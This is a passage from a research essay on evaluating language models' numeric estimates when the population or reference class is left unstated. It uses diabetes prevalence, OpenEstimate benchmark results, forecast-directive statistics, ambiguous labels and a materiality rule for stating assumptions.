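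The team prefers another method, temperature scaling, because it keeps more of the difference between confident and doubtful answers, but their results don't clearly support this preference. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster tells cases apart, was better after Platt scaling (0.170) than after temperature scaling (0.220) in the tests on a small DeepSeek model's token probabilities.

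They also give an example of what can happen when researchers keep only the confident answers. They took about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and measured how strongly changes in consumer prices were related to how "hawkish" the sentences were, meaning how much they favoured tighter policy. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with labels from GPT-5-nano. It fell to 0.026 when they dropped every sentence on which the model's confidence was 90 or lower.

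Wang and colleagues attribute the second drop to miscalibration. That may be right, but the filter also changed the reference class from all the sentences, which the human figure describes, to only those that were easy for the model. If easy sentences have a weaker relation to prices, human labels would produce a lower slope for them too. Calculating the human slope on the same easy sentences would show whether the change in reference class explains the drop.

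### OpenEstimate by dataset

OpenEstimate's questions are about populations, so they are closer to the diabetes question. Renda and colleagues built its 178 statistics from job adverts on Glassdoor, the PitchBook database of private companies and their investors, and the American health survey that supplied the 15.8% figure for diabetes. They used the survey's 2017–2018 data.

To get statistics that nobody had published, their software combined up to three characteristics at random and calculated the average for the matching rows. It kept a combination only if each added characteristic changed the result by at least 5%. The first two columns of results below are for the distributions that OpenAI's o4-mini gave, and the last is for the best models on each dataset:

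| Dataset | Statistics | Closer to the truth than 5 random cases | Closer than 30 random cases | Standard deviations needed to capture 80% of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 43 | 39% | 9% | Under 2 |
| PitchBook | 61 | 60% | 38% | 3 |
| Health survey | 74 | 70% | 36% | Under 2 |

A model's estimate was therefore about as accurate as one based on five cases. It was often more accurate on PitchBook and the health survey, so the models' high average error probably comes largely from occasional very large misses. The estimates still helped when combined with data. Five cases plus o4-mini's estimate were more accurate than the same five cases alone between 72% and 77% of the time.

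The last column compares the models' calibration. If their distributions had the right width, 1.3 standard deviations would capture 80% of the true values. On PitchBook the best models needed three, so their distributions were too narrow by a factor of more than two. On the other two datasets the factor was at most about 1.6.

Renda and colleagues also compared the widths and errors of the models' distributions with those of the five-case estimate, and the results differed by dataset. On Glassdoor, the models' uncertainty was reasonable, but their errors were larger than the five-case estimate's. On PitchBook, the models were more confident and less accurate than the five-case estimate. On the health survey, they were more accurate than on Glassdoor, but several had distributions that were clearly too wide or too narrow. A single calibration figure for all 178 statistics would hide these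 differences, just as the town's 16% hides the difference between young and old.

The table doesn't show that models know more about start-up funding than about salaries, because the five-case estimate is much more accurate when the cases are alike. If salaries have a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, the average of five is typically off by 18%. If funding has a standard deviation of three times its mean, because a few companies raise enormous sums, the average of five is typically off by 134%. A model with an error of 50% on both would do much worse than the five-case estimate on salaries and much better on funding.

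### Do the questions name the right population?

In a Glassdoor question, the system prompt describes the model as an assistant for questions "about the labor market". The main prompt asks for a distribution over the mean of a variable, then gives the variable's description and units. One of the paper's examples is the mean salary of data scientists in Virginia. The fixed wording doesn't mention a year or the website.

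The answers come from a narrower population. According to a copy of the dataset's description, Baselight's *Salary Prediction*, the file contains adverts for technology jobs that were on Glassdoor in 2017. The cleaned version has 742 rows. This leaves several ways for a model to answer a different question from the one in the key:

- *Year.* A model that reads an undated question as being about the present will give a recent salary, and the key holds one from 2017.
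- *Occupation.* If a description mentions only "jobs" in some state, the key still holds the average for technology jobs.
- *Measure.* The file records salary estimates attached to adverts, which may differ from what people in those jobs earn.
- *Labels.* According to Baselight, the column "age" holds the age of the person looking at the job, and "python_yn" records whether that person knows the programming language Python. Each row is an advert, however, and adverts have no single reader. The columns more likely hold the age of the company and whether the advert mentions Python. Any question based on the printed labels would name the wrong class.

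Part of the measured error on Glassdoor could come from mismatched reference classes. Renda and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis, and the wording of the individual descriptions could rule out some of the mismatches.

The effect could be large. Suppose the 2017 adverts average $100,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000, and pay for the same jobs has since risen by 30%. A model that estimated current pay exactly would answer $130,000, which is $30,000 above the 2017 average. The average of five adverts would typically be off by about $18,000. The model's answer would therefore usually be less accurate than the average of five adverts, even though it was correct for current pay.

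The direction of the errors gives the hypothesis some support. Renda and colleagues divided each model's distribution into quarters and counted how often the true value fell into each. More than 25% of the true values fell into the lowest quarter, so the models tended to guess too high. Outdated salaries in the key would have that effect. Confusing technology jobs with all jobs is a less likely explanation, because technology jobs usually pay more and the models would then have guessed too low. But the models also guessed too high on the other two datasets, where rising pay can't be the reason. A general tendency to overestimate might also explain the errors on Glassdoor.

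The other datasets may also have mismatches. One PitchBook question asks for the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten people. Taken literally, that includes bakeries and building firms that never looked for an investor, but the answer key covers only companies in the database. A model that took the question literally would answer far too low, and PitchBook is the dataset on which models often guessed too low as well as too high.

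The paper also gives a *median* deal size as an example of its statistics, although its procedure calculates means. If five deals are worth 1, 1, 2, 3 and 43 million dollars, the median is 2 million and the mean is 10 million. If any description specified the median but the answer key contained the mean, a good answer would look like a large error.

The health survey questions refer to US adults, but the paper's procedure takes an unweighted average of the matching rows. The survey deliberately oversamples some groups, such as older people, and its published weights correct for this. If people aged 60 and over were over-represented by ten percentage points at the expense of those under 40, the unweighted diabetes rate would be about 2.4 points too high. A model that gave the correct national figure would be marked down for the difference.

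A simple test of how much this matters would be to ask each Glassdoor question again with a phrase such as "in technology job adverts posted on Glassdoor in 2017", and compare the errors with and without it. If dates are the problem, the salary errors should shrink a lot. Adding "in 2017–2018" to the questions about body weight should change little, since average weight changes much more slowly than pay. If the salary errors stayed the same, we could conclude that the models either lack information about what these jobs paid in 2017 or make too little use of the date.

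## Scoring an estimate against several true values

A benchmark with one true value per question can't distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that answered for a different class. One way to separate them is to give each question several true values, one for each candidate class, and score the estimate against all of them. But an estimate scored against several values will sometimes match one by luck, so the result depends heavily on how we combine the scores.

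### One class throughout, or the nearest each time

Let e(i, c) be the distance between the model's answer to question i and the true value for class c. With n questions, we can combine these errors in two ways:

- *Fixed-class score:* the smallest value, over all classes c, of (1/n) Σᵢ e(i, c). We average each class's errors over all the questions, then keep the best class.
- *Best-match score:* (1/n) Σᵢ min e(i, c), where the minimum is over the classes. We keep the smallest error on each question, whichever class it comes from, then average.

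The best-match score can never be worse than the fixed-class score, because it allows a new choice of class for every question. In this invented example, the two scores rank a pair of models differently:

| Question | True value, United States | True value, world | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 11% | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 38% | 26% |
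| Average error, United States | | | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Average error, world | | | 10.25 points | 3.25 points |
| Average error, best match | | | 1.5 points | 1 point |

Model A does better on the fixed-class score, with an error of 1.5 points against Model B's 3.25. Model B does better on the best-match score, because each of its answers is one point from either the American or the world value. Model B may be estimating the American value for some questions and the world value for others, or it may estimate both poorly and have come close by chance all four times.

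Best-match scoring, which compares an answer with every accepted reference and keeps the highest score, is common when the answers are words. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) use it in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. One question in their data asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. Granite is right for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor, so a fair scorer has to accept both. This does little harm with words, because a model is unlikely to write "granite" by accident, but a percentage can easily land near one of several true values by chance.

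### How the nearest truth flatters a model

The effect on intervals is even larger. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the true value for any one class only 60% of the time, so the model is clearly overconfident. If there are three candidate true values and the misses are independent, an interval misses all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. It therefore contains at least one about 94% of the time, which makes the model look slightly underconfident.

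| Candidate truths | Contains at least one, if it contains each 60% of the time | Contains at least one, if it contains each 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% |

With ten candidate truths, a model whose intervals are nearly useless would appear almost perfectly calibrated at the 90% level.

Real candidate truths are not independent. The International Diabetes Federation's world figure (11.1%) and the American figure for diagnosed cases (11.3%) are so close that accepting both hardly helps a model. Accepting several truths helps most when they are so far apart that no interval can contain two of them, because the chances then add up. If an interval contains each of three such truths 30% of the time, coverage is 90%, compared with 66% under independence.

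*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from medicine. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin flip is certain to match one of them.

### Checks against a lucky match

The simplest safeguard is to list the classes before looking at any answers, as in the naming test, but an estimate is still more likely to match a true value when several are listed.

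It also helps to choose the class on half of the questions and test it on the other half. On questions 1 and 3, the best class for Model B is the United States, with an average error of one point. On questions 2 and 4, that error rises to 14 points. The United States is also the best class for Model A on questions 1 and 3, but its average error rises only from one point to two on questions 2 and 4. With more questions, one would repeat this for many random halves, because the result of a single split can also be due to chance.

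A third check is to shuffle the true values. There are two useful ways to do this, and they test different things:

- *Swap the class labels within some of the questions.* This leaves the best-match score unchanged but should worsen the fixed-class score of a model that really keeps to one class. Four questions with two classes allow eight distinct arrangements. For Model A, the real labels give a lower fixed-class score than any other arrangement. For Model B, four of the eight arrangements, including the real one, do at least as well as the real labels, so there is no sign that it keeps to a class.
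- *Move each pair of true values to another question.* If we move every pair up one row, and the top pair to the bottom, the best-match score of both models rises to 14.25 points. Both therefore seem to know something about the individual questions, even though Model B doesn't keep to one class.

Four questions are far too few for a real test, since the real labels will score best of eight arrangements one time in eight by luck. Ten questions give 512 arrangements. True values should also be moved only between questions with similar values. Otherwise, a model could score better on the real labels than on shuffled ones just by knowing that diabetes is more common than leprosy.

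### What unnamed answers leave open

These checks can show that a model's answers follow one class more closely than another, but not always that the model used that class.

The American diabetes total of 15.8% is about 42% higher than the Federation's world figure. Suppose that American values exceeded world values by exactly 40% on every question. A model that estimated American values perfectly would give the same answers as a model that estimated world values but made each one 40% too high. Neither more questions of this kind nor any of the safeguards would distinguish the two models.

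To tell the two models apart, we need questions where the ratio between the classes is different. For example, about 28% of American adults with diabetes don't know they have it, compared with 43% worldwide. A model that is accurate for Americans would estimate 28%, and one that overestimates world figures by 40% would estimate 60%.

Even this works only if the error is the same on both questions. A model that answers 15.8% and 28% could still be giving figures for the whole world, but overestimating how common diabetes is and underestimating how many cases go undiagnosed. If any pattern of errors is possible, any set of answers is compatible with any reference class. We have to assume something about the errors, such as that they are small or that they are all off by the same proportion. This is usually sensible, but it assumes part of what we wanted to find out, which is how accurate the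 model is.

### Splitting the error with named answers

Named answers let us measure the model's knowledge of a class directly. Let U be the unnamed answer, N the named answer for the class that the model seems to have used, V the true value for that class, and T the true value for the class that the person asking intended. Then

U − T = (U − N) + (N − V) + (V − T).

N and V cancel out, so the three parts always add up to the total error:

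- U − N is the *naming gap*. It should be close to zero if we have identified the right class.
- N − V is the *knowledge error*, which is how wrong the model is about the class it used.
- V − T is the *class mismatch*, which is the difference between the correct values for the two classes.

This split is a proposal made here and not an established method, so it has no track record with real models. Two invented models show what it can do. The person asking wants the American total of 15.8%, and both models answer 11%:

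| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with no class named | 11% | 11% |
| Answer for the United States, all cases | 16% | 11% |
| Answer for the world, all cases | 11% | 7% |
| Class the model seems to have used | World | United States |
| Naming gap | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge error | −0.1 points | −4.8 points |
| Class mismatch | −4.7 points | 0 |
| Total error | −4.8 points | −4.8 points |

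Model C has accurate figures for both populations but answered for the wrong one, while Model D answered for the right population with an inaccurate figure. A single answer key would penalise them equally, and best-match scoring would penalise neither, because 11% is close to the world figure.

The diagnosis depends on which official figure we trust. The table uses the Federation's worldwide figure of 11.1%. If we use the World Health Organization's 14% instead, Model C's knowledge error becomes −3 points and its class mismatch only −1.8, so knowledge error now makes up most of the total. Splitting the error this way can't resolve the disagreement between the two organisations.

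Knowledge error and class mismatch can also cancel out. Suppose a model answers for the world but wrongly puts the world figure at 16%. Its knowledge error is +4.9 points and its class mismatch is −4.7, so its total error is only 0.2, and the answer would score as excellent on an ordinary benchmark. Each part can also cancel across questions, so when averaging over many of them, we should report the typical size of each part as well as its signed average.

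If the model blends two classes, the split doesn't give a clear answer. Suppose a model answers 13% with no class named, 16% for the United States and 11% for the world. Using the American class, the parts are −3, +0.2 and 0 percentage points. Using the world class, they are +2, −0.1 and −4.7. Both sets add up to −2.8, but the naming gap (the first part) is large in both, so neither class explains the unnamed answer well enough to show what went wrong.

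### Forecasts with an unknown directive

Statisticians have worked out the theory of a closely related problem. A forecaster who is unsure about the future may report the mean of the possible outcomes, the median or some other summary. A *directive* is an instruction to report a particular summary. Often the forecaster receives none and just gives a "best prediction".

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) shows how misleading the scores can then be. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows how the price is generated and reports its true mean for each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

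| Forecaster | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day in question, has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist scores best on the last measure.

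This happens because squared error is lowest for the mean, while absolute error is lowest for the median. In this simulation, occasional very high prices pull the mean up, so the median is only 45.5% of the mean. If the statistician had reported the median instead, the absolute error would have been 0.86, well below the pessimist's. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster needs to know either the directive or the scoring rule in advance. The same applies to reference classes, since a good estimate for one class can score worse than a bad estimate when the answer key uses a different class.

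Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, ask what we can learn about the directive afterwards, from a series of forecasts and outcomes. They start from conditions that a good forecast must satisfy. Let X be the forecast, Y the outcome and W anything the forecaster knew at the time. If the forecaster reports the mean and uses all the available information, then

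E[(X − Y)W] = 0 for every such W,

where E means the long-run average. In other words, the forecast errors average zero and have no relationship with anything the forecaster knew. If errors tended to be positive after a good quarter, for example, the forecaster could have improved the forecasts by allowing for this.

A forecaster may instead report a *quantile*, which is the value that the outcome has a given probability τ of not exceeding. The median is the quantile with τ = 0.5. The condition becomes

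E[(1{Y ≤ X} − τ)W] = 0 for every such W,

where 1{Y ≤ X} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 if it is above.

Suppose we have 100 forecasts, and 59 of the outcomes are at or below their forecasts. With W = 1, the condition gives τ = 0.59, so the forecaster seems to aim somewhat above the median. We then split the forecasts into the 50 highest and the 50 lowest. If the outcome is at or below the forecast in 30 of the high cases and 29 of the low ones, a constant τ of 0.59 fits well. If the counts are 42 and 17, the total is still 59, but no single quantile describes both groups.

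Schmidt and colleagues turn this comparison into an estimate and a test:

1. Choose several *instruments*, which are pieces of information W that the forecaster had. They recommend including the forecast itself.
2. For each possible value of τ, calculate the average of (1{Y ≤ X} − τ)W for every instrument. Call the list of averages g.
3. Choose the τ that brings these averages closest to zero, giving more weight to the ones that the data measure precisely. Statisticians call this the *generalised method of moments*.
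4. Calculate J = T g′Σ⁻¹g, where T is the number of forecasts and Σ describes how much the terms behind the averages vary together. If the forecasts are optimal for some τ, then J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q − p degrees of freedom, where q is the number of instruments and p the number of unknowns.
5. If J is too large, reject the idea that any τ makes the forecasts optimal.

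The level τ can also follow a rule, such as rising with the forecast. The method then estimates the rule, and the test works the same way.

The test's ability to reject a wrong rule depends heavily on the choice of instruments. In one simulation with 100 forecasts, the test rejected a wrong rule for τ 68% of the time when the forecast was among the instruments. Without the forecast, it did so 11% of the time, little more than the test's 10% false-alarm rate. Instruments play much the same role as questions on which the candidate classes have clearly different values.

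### When two directives give the same number

Summaries can collide, as classes can. If the forecaster's distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median are equal. Reporting either one then gives the same forecasts, so no amount of data can show which one the forecaster had in mind.

Other pairs of directives can also fit the same forecast. An *expectile* generalises the mean as a quantile generalises the median, because it depends on how far outcomes fall on either side of it and not just how often. Schmidt and colleagues simulated forecasts a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean of a normal distribution. The 0.40 quantile and the 0.35 expectile are equally valid descriptions of these forecasts.

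In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) report the set of readings under which the forecasts could be rational, given the data. They consider the mean, the median, the mode (the most likely value) and mixtures of the three. With symmetric outcomes, the set may contain every reading. It may also be empty, which means that the forecasts are not rational under any of these readings.

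They applied this to 3,916 predictions by Americans of their own earnings four months ahead. As a group, the predictions were consistent with the mode, but not with the mean or the median. People may have been reporting the earnings they thought most likely. However, the test is worse at detecting errors in forecasts of the mode, so predictions pass most easily when they are treated as forecasts of the mode. For respondents under 40 with below-median incomes for their age group, the set of measures consistent with the predictions was empty.

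An audit of a language model could report its results in the same way, by listing every class the model's answers don't rule out. An empty list would be good evidence that the model was wrong, if the audit included all the reasonable classes.

### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

Before each meeting on interest rates, the staff of the US Federal Reserve forecast economic growth. Schmidt and colleagues analysed their forecasts for the next quarter from 1969 to 2012, which gave 176 quarters. They treated the forecasts as quantiles and compared those made near the end of the previous quarter with those made around its middle:

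| Forecast | Rule for the quantile | Estimate | p-value of the optimality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the quarter | Constant | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Middle of the quarter | Constant | – | 0.05 |
| Middle of the quarter | Depends on predicted growth | Rises with predicted growth | 0.49 |

A low p-value is evidence against the rule. The late forecasts fit a constant quantile slightly above the median. The mid-quarter forecasts fit a constant quantile poorly, though their p-value of 0.05 is borderline. They fit well if the quantile rises with predicted growth x as Φ(−0.10 + 0.11x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The quantile is then 0.46 when predicted growth is zero and 0.63 when it is 4%, so the staff tended to predict too much growth when they expected the economy to do well. The evidence about recessions is inconclusive.

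Allowing the quantile to vary makes it easier to find an interpretation that fits, just as best-match scoring makes it easier to find a class that fits. But the rule has only two unknowns for 176 forecasts, so the test could still have rejected it. If the quantile could have taken any value in any quarter, every forecast would have been optimal.

Dimitriadis and colleagues studied nearly the same mid-quarter forecasts, for 1967 to 2015. They rejected the median and the mode, and concluded that the staff were reporting the mean. Both studies' descriptions can be true. The mean of a lopsided distribution is not at the median, and if the distribution's shape changes with expected growth, the quantile at which the mean falls will change too. The two studies considered different families of directives, and each found one in its own family that fitted.

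The result also depends on which growth figure counts as the truth, since statistical agencies revise their figures for years. Dimitriadis and colleagues could accept only the mean and readings close to it when they used the first or second published figures, but they could also accept the median when they used the latest ones.

### Forecasters who may be predicting different figures

These revisions are an even closer parallel to reference classes, because each release of the data is a separate candidate for the true value, and the releases can differ greatly. Clements (2017) gives an example in *Do forecasters target first or later releases of national accounts data?* The first estimate of growth in American residential investment in the third quarter of 1976 was below 3%, a later one was nearly 16%, and the figure eventually settled at about −5%.

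Clements tried to work out which release professional forecasters were trying to predict. Let f be the forecast, y₁ the first published figure and y₂ a later one. He estimated

y₁ − f = α + β(y₂ − y₁) + error.

If a forecaster aims at the first figure, the forecast error should be unrelated to the later revision, so β is 0. If the forecaster aims at the later figure, β is −1. Values in between suggest that the forecaster gives some weight to each figure, much like the fitted weights for a model that blends two reference classes.

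The method works only if forecasters could have predicted the revision from information available at the time. Otherwise, the best forecast of the first figure is also the best forecast of the later one, and nobody can tell which was the target. Clements found that revisions were hard to predict for all five economic series he studied, which makes the method's estimates unreliable.

For every series except economic growth, between 14% and 30% of the regular forecasters, only three to seven people, seemed to put some weight on the later figure. Clements used a 10% significance level, so about one forecaster in ten would pass the test by chance, and 14% is therefore very little evidence. The journal version, Clements (2019), limits the finding to consumer spending and a measure of inflation.

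He also points out that some apparent disagreement among forecasters could arise because they are predicting different releases, just as two language models can give different diabetes rates without disagreeing about any fact.

### Where the analogy with classes breaks

The theory of unknown directives assumes that the forecasts are optimal. This assumption lets Schmidt and colleagues interpret outcomes that fall below the forecast 59% of the time as a sign of the directive rather than of a mistaken forecaster. Their test can reject the assumption when the errors follow a pattern that no directive in the family explains. But it can't distinguish a forecaster who is consistently too optimistic by the right amount from one who reports a high quantile.

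The theory gets its results by ruling out ignorance as an explanation for wrong answers. We can't reasonably do this for language models, because ignorance is always a plausible explanation, as *OpenEstimate* showed. With reference classes, we want to tell whether a model was ignorant or was estimating for a different class.

The standard theory also has only one outcome. The mean and the median both summarise the same uncertainty about next quarter's growth, whereas the American and world diabetes rates are different facts. A model can have good information about one rate and none about the other. Clements's releases are closer to reference classes because each has its own value, but he too assumes that forecasters use their information well.

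However, an auditor can ask a language model again with the reference class named, and so doesn't have to assume what information the model has. Economists usually can't repeat a question this way. For example, they can't go back to 1975 and ask the Federal Reserve's staff for a median instead of a mean.

### When the truth itself is disputed

Researchers who compare models with human judgements have a similar problem, because people often disagree about the right label for an image or a sentence. The researchers usually treat the most common label as the truth. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how this can make a model's confidence less well calibrated.

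In their simplest example, some items are ambiguous, with a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another. A majority vote always produces the first label. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit the voted labels reduced its calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. It also raised the error against the labels people would actually give from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it made the model nearly certain about items on which people disagree.

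Suppose 70% of the people who ask about diabetes mean American adults and 30% mean the whole world. An answer key with only the American figure would reward a model for being certain of 15.8%, even though that answer would be wrong for the other 30%.

Tao and colleagues address this by fitting the model's confidence to the full spread of labels. On four sets of images and texts, this reduced the calibration error by 55% to 87% compared with a standard correction based on votes, though two of the four used simulated annotators. Using one randomly chosen label per item worked about as well. If this also holds for reference classes, a benchmark's designers could ask just one person per question which one they meant, as long as there were enough questions.

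A similar method works for ranges of answers. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied a system that lists possible diagnoses for a skin condition. They calibrated the lists to include the voted diagnosis 72% of the time, but the lists fell short of that level by about 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations. Drawing the calibration labels at random from the experts' spread of opinions removed the shortfall.

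We could draw a true value at random for each estimate in the same way, weighting each class by how often people mean it. Unlike best-match scoring, this doesn't inflate the model's score, because the draw doesn't depend on the model's answer. If the intervals contain the true value for each class 60% of the time, they will also contain the randomly drawn value 60% of the time, not 94%. The main obstacle is that we rarely know how often people mean each class. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect, because one of two doctors who disagree about a patient may be wrong, while the American and world figures can both be right.

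A single answer can also hide other answers that a person or a model would have accepted. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) consider people who must label a comment as toxic or not. Someone who thinks both labels are reasonable still has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes careless mistakes, the choices reveal which labels people find acceptable only if the task is fully specified, for example by adding a "maybe" option. Similarly, a model's single answer of "16%" doesn't show which other estimates it would have accepted.

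Guerdan and colleagues also prove that two measures of performance can rank systems in opposite orders unless one is an order-preserving rescaling of the other. The fixed-class and best-match scores ranked Models A and B in opposite orders. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models as judges of toxic comments, the usual way of choosing a judge picked one that performed up to 34% worse than the best alternative. The size of this gap depends on their assumptions, because the data recorded only the single label each person chose and the team had to model which other labels that person would have accepted.

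One practical response is to separate the disputed questions from the rest. Elangovan and colleagues did this with 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, and compared several models with three other radiologists. They used the F1 score, which falls when a reader misses findings or reports false ones and is 1 for a perfect reader. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, the results were:

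| Agreement among the five radiologists | Other radiologists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all or all agree | 0.98 | More than 0.22 lower for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 |
| Three against two | 0.72 | About 0.76 |

The models' scores were about the same in both groups, but the radiologists' scores fell sharply when the answer key was in dispute. An average over all the X-rays would hide most of the difference between the models and the radiologists. Staliūnaitė and colleagues similarly found that a model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes well on questions with one answer but much less well on questions with several.

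An estimation question is undisputed when all the candidate true values agree. Undisputed questions can't show which class a model used, but they are ideal for measuring what it knows. If the American and world rates of some condition are both 9%, an estimate of 14% is wrong for both populations. If a model's errors are just as large on undisputed questions as on questions where the classes differ, class mismatch probably explains little of its poor score. If its errors are much smaller on undisputed questions, mismatch is a better explanation, although we would have to check that those questions aren't simply easier.

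## When an unstated choice is defensible

An estimate can be right for a reasonable class and still mislead the person who asked. Whether a model may leave its class unstated depends on three separate judgements:

- *Admissible.* The wording of the question allows the class.
- *Likely.* The person asking most probably meant it.
- *Harmless.* Leaving the class unstated doesn't lead the person to a false belief or a worse decision.

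Suppose a model answers the diabetes question with "about 16%", which is the share of American adults who have diabetes, diagnosed or not. Nothing in the question excludes that reference class, so it is admissible whoever is asking, but the other two judgements depend on the person.

A student who needs a number for an essay could be anywhere, so it is hard to say which reference class she most likely meant. If the essay is about the United States, leaving the class unstated does her little harm. If it is about global health, she will write that 16% of the world's adults have diabetes, which is higher than either official world figure.

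An American doctor probably did mean American adults, so leaving out the country does no harm, but leaving out the measure might. Suppose 11% of her adult patients have a diagnosis, close to the national rate of 11.3% that Gwira and colleagues reported. If she compares that with the model's 16%, she may wrongly conclude that her patients are unusually healthy.

A health planner in India almost certainly meant people in India, not Americans. A national survey described in *Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment and Control of Diabetes in India* found that 9.3% of people aged 18 to 69 had diabetes, and almost half of them didn't know it. For every million adults, a plan based on 16% would allow for 160,000 people with diabetes instead of 93,000. The planner might not notice the error, because other recent Indian surveys found rates from 5% to 17%.

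### The argument for silent defaults

People leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. The philosopher Paul Grice described this in 1975 as a maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who asks for the highest mountain means the highest in the world and would find it tiresome to have to say so. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following a partner's building instructions rarely asked about ambiguous phrases and usually assumed a meaning and acted on it.

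Asking questions also burdens the user. According to *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that stops to ask interrupts the person and holds up the work until they reply, and asking too many questions erodes trust.

But leaving something out works only if both sides would fill the gap in the same way. An American and an Indian may each omit the country because it seems obvious, and both will type the same words. The people in the building task also sometimes had to clarify ambiguities later because they had presumed an answer instead of resolving them.

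The burden of asking users clarifying questions also doesn't justify leaving "in the United States" out of an answer. *Global estimates of country health indicators* reproduces international guidelines for publishing health estimates, which include an 18-item checklist. The first item is to define the indicator, the population and the period. A chatbot hardly needs to satisfy all 18, but it can satisfy the first in one line: "15.8% of US adults aged 20 and over in 2021–2023, including undiagnosed cases."

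### The argument against them

A fluently worded estimate hides the model's choice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the vaguer questions to three AI agents that search the web and write reports. The reports met the original need less well, but for the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. Checking the citations would therefore not have revealed the problem. Wen and colleagues also studied 176 cases in which researchers had added missing information to their first question. The most common omission, in 45% of cases, was the scope, such as the place, period or population.

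Unstated defaults also fail the same people each time. In the mutual-fund study by Yadav and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that an investor of unknown residency was a resident, which is wrong for every non-resident.

Suppose again that 70% of the people who ask about diabetes mean Americans and 30% mean the world. If the model doesn't say which population its figure describes, it is most accurate when it always gives the American figure, which is right for the 70% and always wrong for the 30%. Choosing at random in those proportions would spread the errors across both groups, but the model would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

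No answer can state every choice behind it. A diabetes rate depends on the blood test, the threshold, the survey and the weighting method, and most readers don't want these details. An unstated choice does no harm if it makes no difference to the answer, so anyone who objects to unstated choices needs a way to pick out the ones that matter.

### The materiality rule

Yadav and colleagues propose such a test. A choice is *material* if changing it moves the answer by more than a set tolerance, and only material choices need to be stated. For fund returns, they set the tolerance at 5% of the correct value or half a percentage point, whichever is larger.

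They also rank the possible responses. The model should use what it knows about the user if it can. Otherwise it should state the basis of its answer and name the material alternatives. It should ask the user only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data can't support one.

Applied to the American total of 15.8%, the same tolerance is about 0.8 points:

| Change to the class | New value | Difference | Material? |
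|---|---|---|---|
| Include 18- and 19-year-olds | About 15.3% | 0.5 points | No |
| Adjust for age | 14.3% | 1.5 points | Yes |
| Count diagnosed cases only | 11.3% | 4.5 points | Yes |
| World instead of United States | 11.1% | 4.7 points | Yes |

(The first row assumes that people aged 18 and 19 make up 3% of adults and that almost none of them have diabetes.)

Tests of whether the choice matters should change one thing at a time. Counting all cases instead of only diagnosed ones raises the American rate from 11.3% to 15.8%, and switching only the place, from America to the world, lowers it to about 6%. Changing both at once moves the rate by only 0.2 points, which would wrongly suggest that the choice is immaterial.

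The result also depends on who sets the tolerance. For the fund in the study's main example, the two plans' returns differ by 0.75 points and the tolerance is 0.74, so a slightly looser rule would have let a model ignore the difference. A better rule would base the tolerance on the user's decision. A one-point error hardly matters in a student's essay, but for the planner it affects 10,000 people in every million.

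A model can apply the rule only if it has information about the alternatives. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings a question has from those a particular model can answer. A model that has only the American figure can't determine whether the world figure is different, which is a good reason for it to name the country anyway.

Pu and colleagues measure something similar by deleting a detail from a task and running AI agents on it several times. They call the missing detail *benign* if the agents always succeed, *divergent* if results vary, and usually *outcome-critical* if the agents always fail. This avoids guessing which details matter, but success means doing what the task's author had in mind, so a default that is benign for that author could fail someone who wanted something else.

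### Checking and prevention

Yadav and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch unstated choices. They gave 162 answers from their first study, in which models had seen one ambiguously labelled record, to GPT-6.1 Sol. Of these answers, 96 were wrong. In 44, the answering model had put the user's label on a figure that measured something else (a *mislabel*), and in 52 it had answered one reading of a vague question without saying so (a *silent reading*). Another 61 answers were acceptable.

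| What the judge received | Mislabels identified, of 44 | Wrong answers passed, of 96 | Acceptable answers rejected, of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading, data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Intended reading, data, field descriptions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Data, field descriptions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

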